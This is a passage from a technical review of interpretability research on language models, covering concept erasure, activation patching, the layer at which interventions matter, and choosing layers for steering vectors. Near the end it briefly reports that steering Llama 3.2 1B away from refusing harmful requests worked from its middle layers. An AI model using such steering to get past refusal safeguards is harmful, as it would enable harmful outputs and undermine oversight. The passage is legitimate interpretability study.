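Jiang applied the same method to newer models and measured the relative drop in accuracy, $(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{edited}})/(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{chance}})$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy. A drop of 1 means that accuracy fell to chance. On parity and a task that requires tracking the order of three items, erasing a subspace caused drops between 0.78 and 0.98 in the small models in nine of ten combinations. Deleting random subspaces of the same size caused drops of at most 0.04. The models therefore depended heavily on these subspaces, although deleting a single direction had reduced accuracy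 little.

The exception was Mamba on parity, where erasure reduced performance by an average of 0.46. In one training run, erasing 23 directions reduced a new probe to chance but did not reduce the model's performance. One possible explanation is that a nonlinear trace remained. But the erasure was at the model's last layer, where little computation remains to decode such a trace, so a problem with the probe or the edit is also plausible.

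Jiang then tested two pretrained models after fine-tuning them on each task, with a limit of 256 deleted directions out of 768:

| Model and task | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy | Cost of erasure | Cost of random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, parity | 140 | 53.8% | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 255 | 63.5% | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-160M, bracket depth | 256 | 42.0% | 0.92 | 0.42 |
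| Mamba-130M, bracket depth | 256 | 49.2% | 0.71 | 0.10 |

Chance accuracy is 50% for parity and 9.1% for bracket depth. Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance before the limit, so most of these erasures were incomplete. The harm from erasure also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

Jiang treats the measured damage as a lower bound on the damage from complete erasure. That is reasonable only if the damage comes from losing the concept. The random subspaces had as many dimensions as the erased ones but not necessarily the same variance, so erasing the concept subspaces may have done more damage partly because it removed more of the activation. Jiang's controls for single directions did match the variance.

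### Patching activations between inputs

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. A researcher might run the model on a French text and an English text, then replace the activation at one layer and token of the English run with the corresponding one from the French run. If $s$ is the model's score (logit) for the answer that fits the French text, the recovery is

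$$r = \frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{English}}}{s_{\text{French}}-s_{\text{English}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the patch is enough to restore the French run's score. Jiang patched the second-to-last layer of Mamba-130M in this way, using pairs of inputs with different answers. Recovery was 97.5% on parity and 98.4% on bracket depth. Patching the last layer always gives 100% recovery, because only the normalisation and output head come after it.

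These patches replaced the whole activation at one token, so they show that the vector contained enough information to restore the answer, not which part of it mattered. Researchers can test one direction by patching only the component along a unit vector $v$:

$$h' = h_{\text{English}} + \big(v\cdot(h_{\text{French}}-h_{\text{English}})\big)\,v.$$

But success with a single direction can be misleading. As Jiang describes it, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed that a patch can change the output as if a feature had changed, even though it works through a dormant pathway.

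Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is +1 for French and −1 for English, but no later layer uses it. The second coordinate is 0 for both languages, but later layers would produce French if it were positive. The activations are therefore $(1, 0)$ for French and $(-1, 0)$ for English. If we patch along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the English activation becomes

$$(-1,0)+\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0,1).$$

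The second coordinate is now positive, so the model produces French. This doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction to represent French. The direction combines the first coordinate, which varies with language but doesn't affect the output, and the second, which affects the output but never varies without an intervention.

Patching either coordinate alone has no effect, and patching the whole activation has none either. So if patching one direction has an effect but patching the whole activation does not, that is a warning sign of this problem.

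It is less clear when to call such an effect an illusion. A coordinate that stays at zero on one dataset may be active on another, so the pathway may be dormant only in the experiment. Useful directions in real networks may also have a component that later layers ignore, and that alone doesn't make them spurious. The researcher needs to show that the component that changes the output also varies across ordinary inputs.

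### Where the damage is greatest

The layer where a probe works best need not be the one where an intervention matters most. Jiang deleted the probe's direction at each layer of three pretrained models that had been fine-tuned on bracket depth:

| Model | Most accurate probe | Drop there | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Layer 11 | 18.6% | 30.2%, at layer 7 |
| Pythia-410M | Layer 22 | 3.8% | 21.2%, at layer 9 |
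| Mamba-130M | Layer 23 | 0.7% | 46.3%, at layer 19 |

The difference is clear for Mamba but less certain for the Pythia models, where the largest drops had standard deviations of 19 and 23 percentage points across four training runs. The difference also depends on the task, since on parity both peaks were at layer 11 in Pythia-160M. These deletions removed single directions, so they show how sensitive the model is to losing one form of the concept, but they don't show where the model relies on the concept most.

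Jiang compares this result with a finding by Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) about factual knowledge. They used causal tracing, a form of patching used to find which activations restore a correct answer after the input is corrupted. The layers they identified this way didn't predict which layer was best to edit when changing a fact. Their measurements differ from Jiang's, but in both cases the best layer for one purpose wasn't necessarily the best for another. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, likewise found that changing selected neurons only at the best probe layer shifted the probe's predictions but almost never produced the intended label.

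Even complete erasure would not show where a computation happens. Suppose layer 1 forms a representation of French and only layer 10 uses it. Erasing the concept from the residual stream after any of layers 1 to 9 would do the same damage, although layers 2 to 9 don't use it. Erasing it after layer 10 would do no damage. A series of erasures can therefore show how deep into the model the information still matters, but a large effect at one layer doesn't mean that layer forms or uses it.

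Later layers may also rebuild what an erasure removes. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes at later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. After erasure from the second half of the network, they lost 17 to 46 points. If early erasure has little effect, the reason may therefore be that the model can recover the information from the rest of the activation.

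The results of these tests on BERT differed from its layer profile. With the words visible, probes could read coarse parts of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but erasing this information did the most damage at layer 11, where word prediction accuracy fell by about 41 points. With the words hidden, erasure mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers. Only the effect around layer 3 fits the idea that BERT processes parts of speech early.

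### Choosing a layer for steering

As a formula, steering with a direction $d$, usually the mean difference, is

$$h' = h + \alpha d,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the output changes as intended, the added direction was sufficient to cause the change. The model may not use that direction on ordinary inputs, because steering can activate a dormant pathway just as patching can.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a way to choose the layer without training a probe. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix $W_U$ to an earlier layer's activations. For $N$ prompts with correct next tokens $t_i$, the linear accessibility of layer $\ell$ is

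$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_v\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_v = t_i\Big],$$

the share of prompts for which the layer's activations already produce the right token. Billa recommends steering at the layer where this share is highest.

The main test used five kinds of prompt in Gemma 2 2B, including arithmetic and sequences such as the days of the week. For each kind, Billa chose a target token and steered prompts with other answers towards it. The table shows how much the target's probability rose at the layer chosen by each method:

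| Prompts | Best of all layers | Highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ | Second-to-last layer | Most accurate trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word transformation | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogy | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The method chose the best layer or one almost as good every time, but always steering at the second-to-last layer did nearly as well. The result for geography depends on excluding the last layer, because $A_{\text{lin}}$ otherwise selects it, and steering there achieves only 0.1% of the best effect. Billa computed the steering direction from only four target prompts for word transformation and three for analogy.

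The comparison with trained probes is hard to interpret. Billa reports that logistic regression was over 93% accurate at every layer and concludes that it finds some separating direction in each. But if the probes distinguished prompts with the target answer from the rest, as the description suggests, always predicting "not the target" would have been 98% accurate on the sequence prompts, since only 10 of the 433 had the target answer. Selecting the layer by balanced accuracy or AUROC would test trained probes more fairly.

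$A_{\text{lin}}$ also helped predict which concepts could be steered. In five models, its peak value had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect across 23 or 24 pairs of answers, such as "metal" and "wood". Part of this correlation comes from concepts where both values were near zero. Among concepts with a peak $A_{\text{lin}}$ above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma 2 2B but at least 0.84 in the other three models. Some of the paper's figures conflict. For example, the steering effect for gender in Gemma is 0.012 in the paper's text and 0.151 in a table.

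Billa also trained MLP probes to predict the correct token, and they succeeded at much earlier layers than the logit lens. For sequences, the MLP reached 91% accuracy at layer 5, while $A_{\text{lin}}$ was still zero at layer 15. Billa attributes such gaps to nonlinear encoding. But the MLP was trained on labelled prompts, whereas the logit lens uses a fixed matrix designed for the last layer. Testing a linear probe trained on the same prompts would be necessary to show that the concept was encoded nonlinearly at layer 5, and not just linearly along directions that the output matrix doesn't use.

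The method fits Billa's test closely because both depend on the probability of a single output token. It favours layers where a direction can affect that token almost directly, which may not be the layers that use the concept in earlier computations. In a separate test on Llama 3.2 1B, steering the model away from refusing harmful requests worked well from the middle layer onwards. Billa measured how well each layer separated harmful from harmless prompts, rather than $A_{\text{lin}}$, and this separation had a rank correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect across layers. A measure of readability may therefore predict steering better for behaviour that unfolds over a whole reply than it did for single-token answers.
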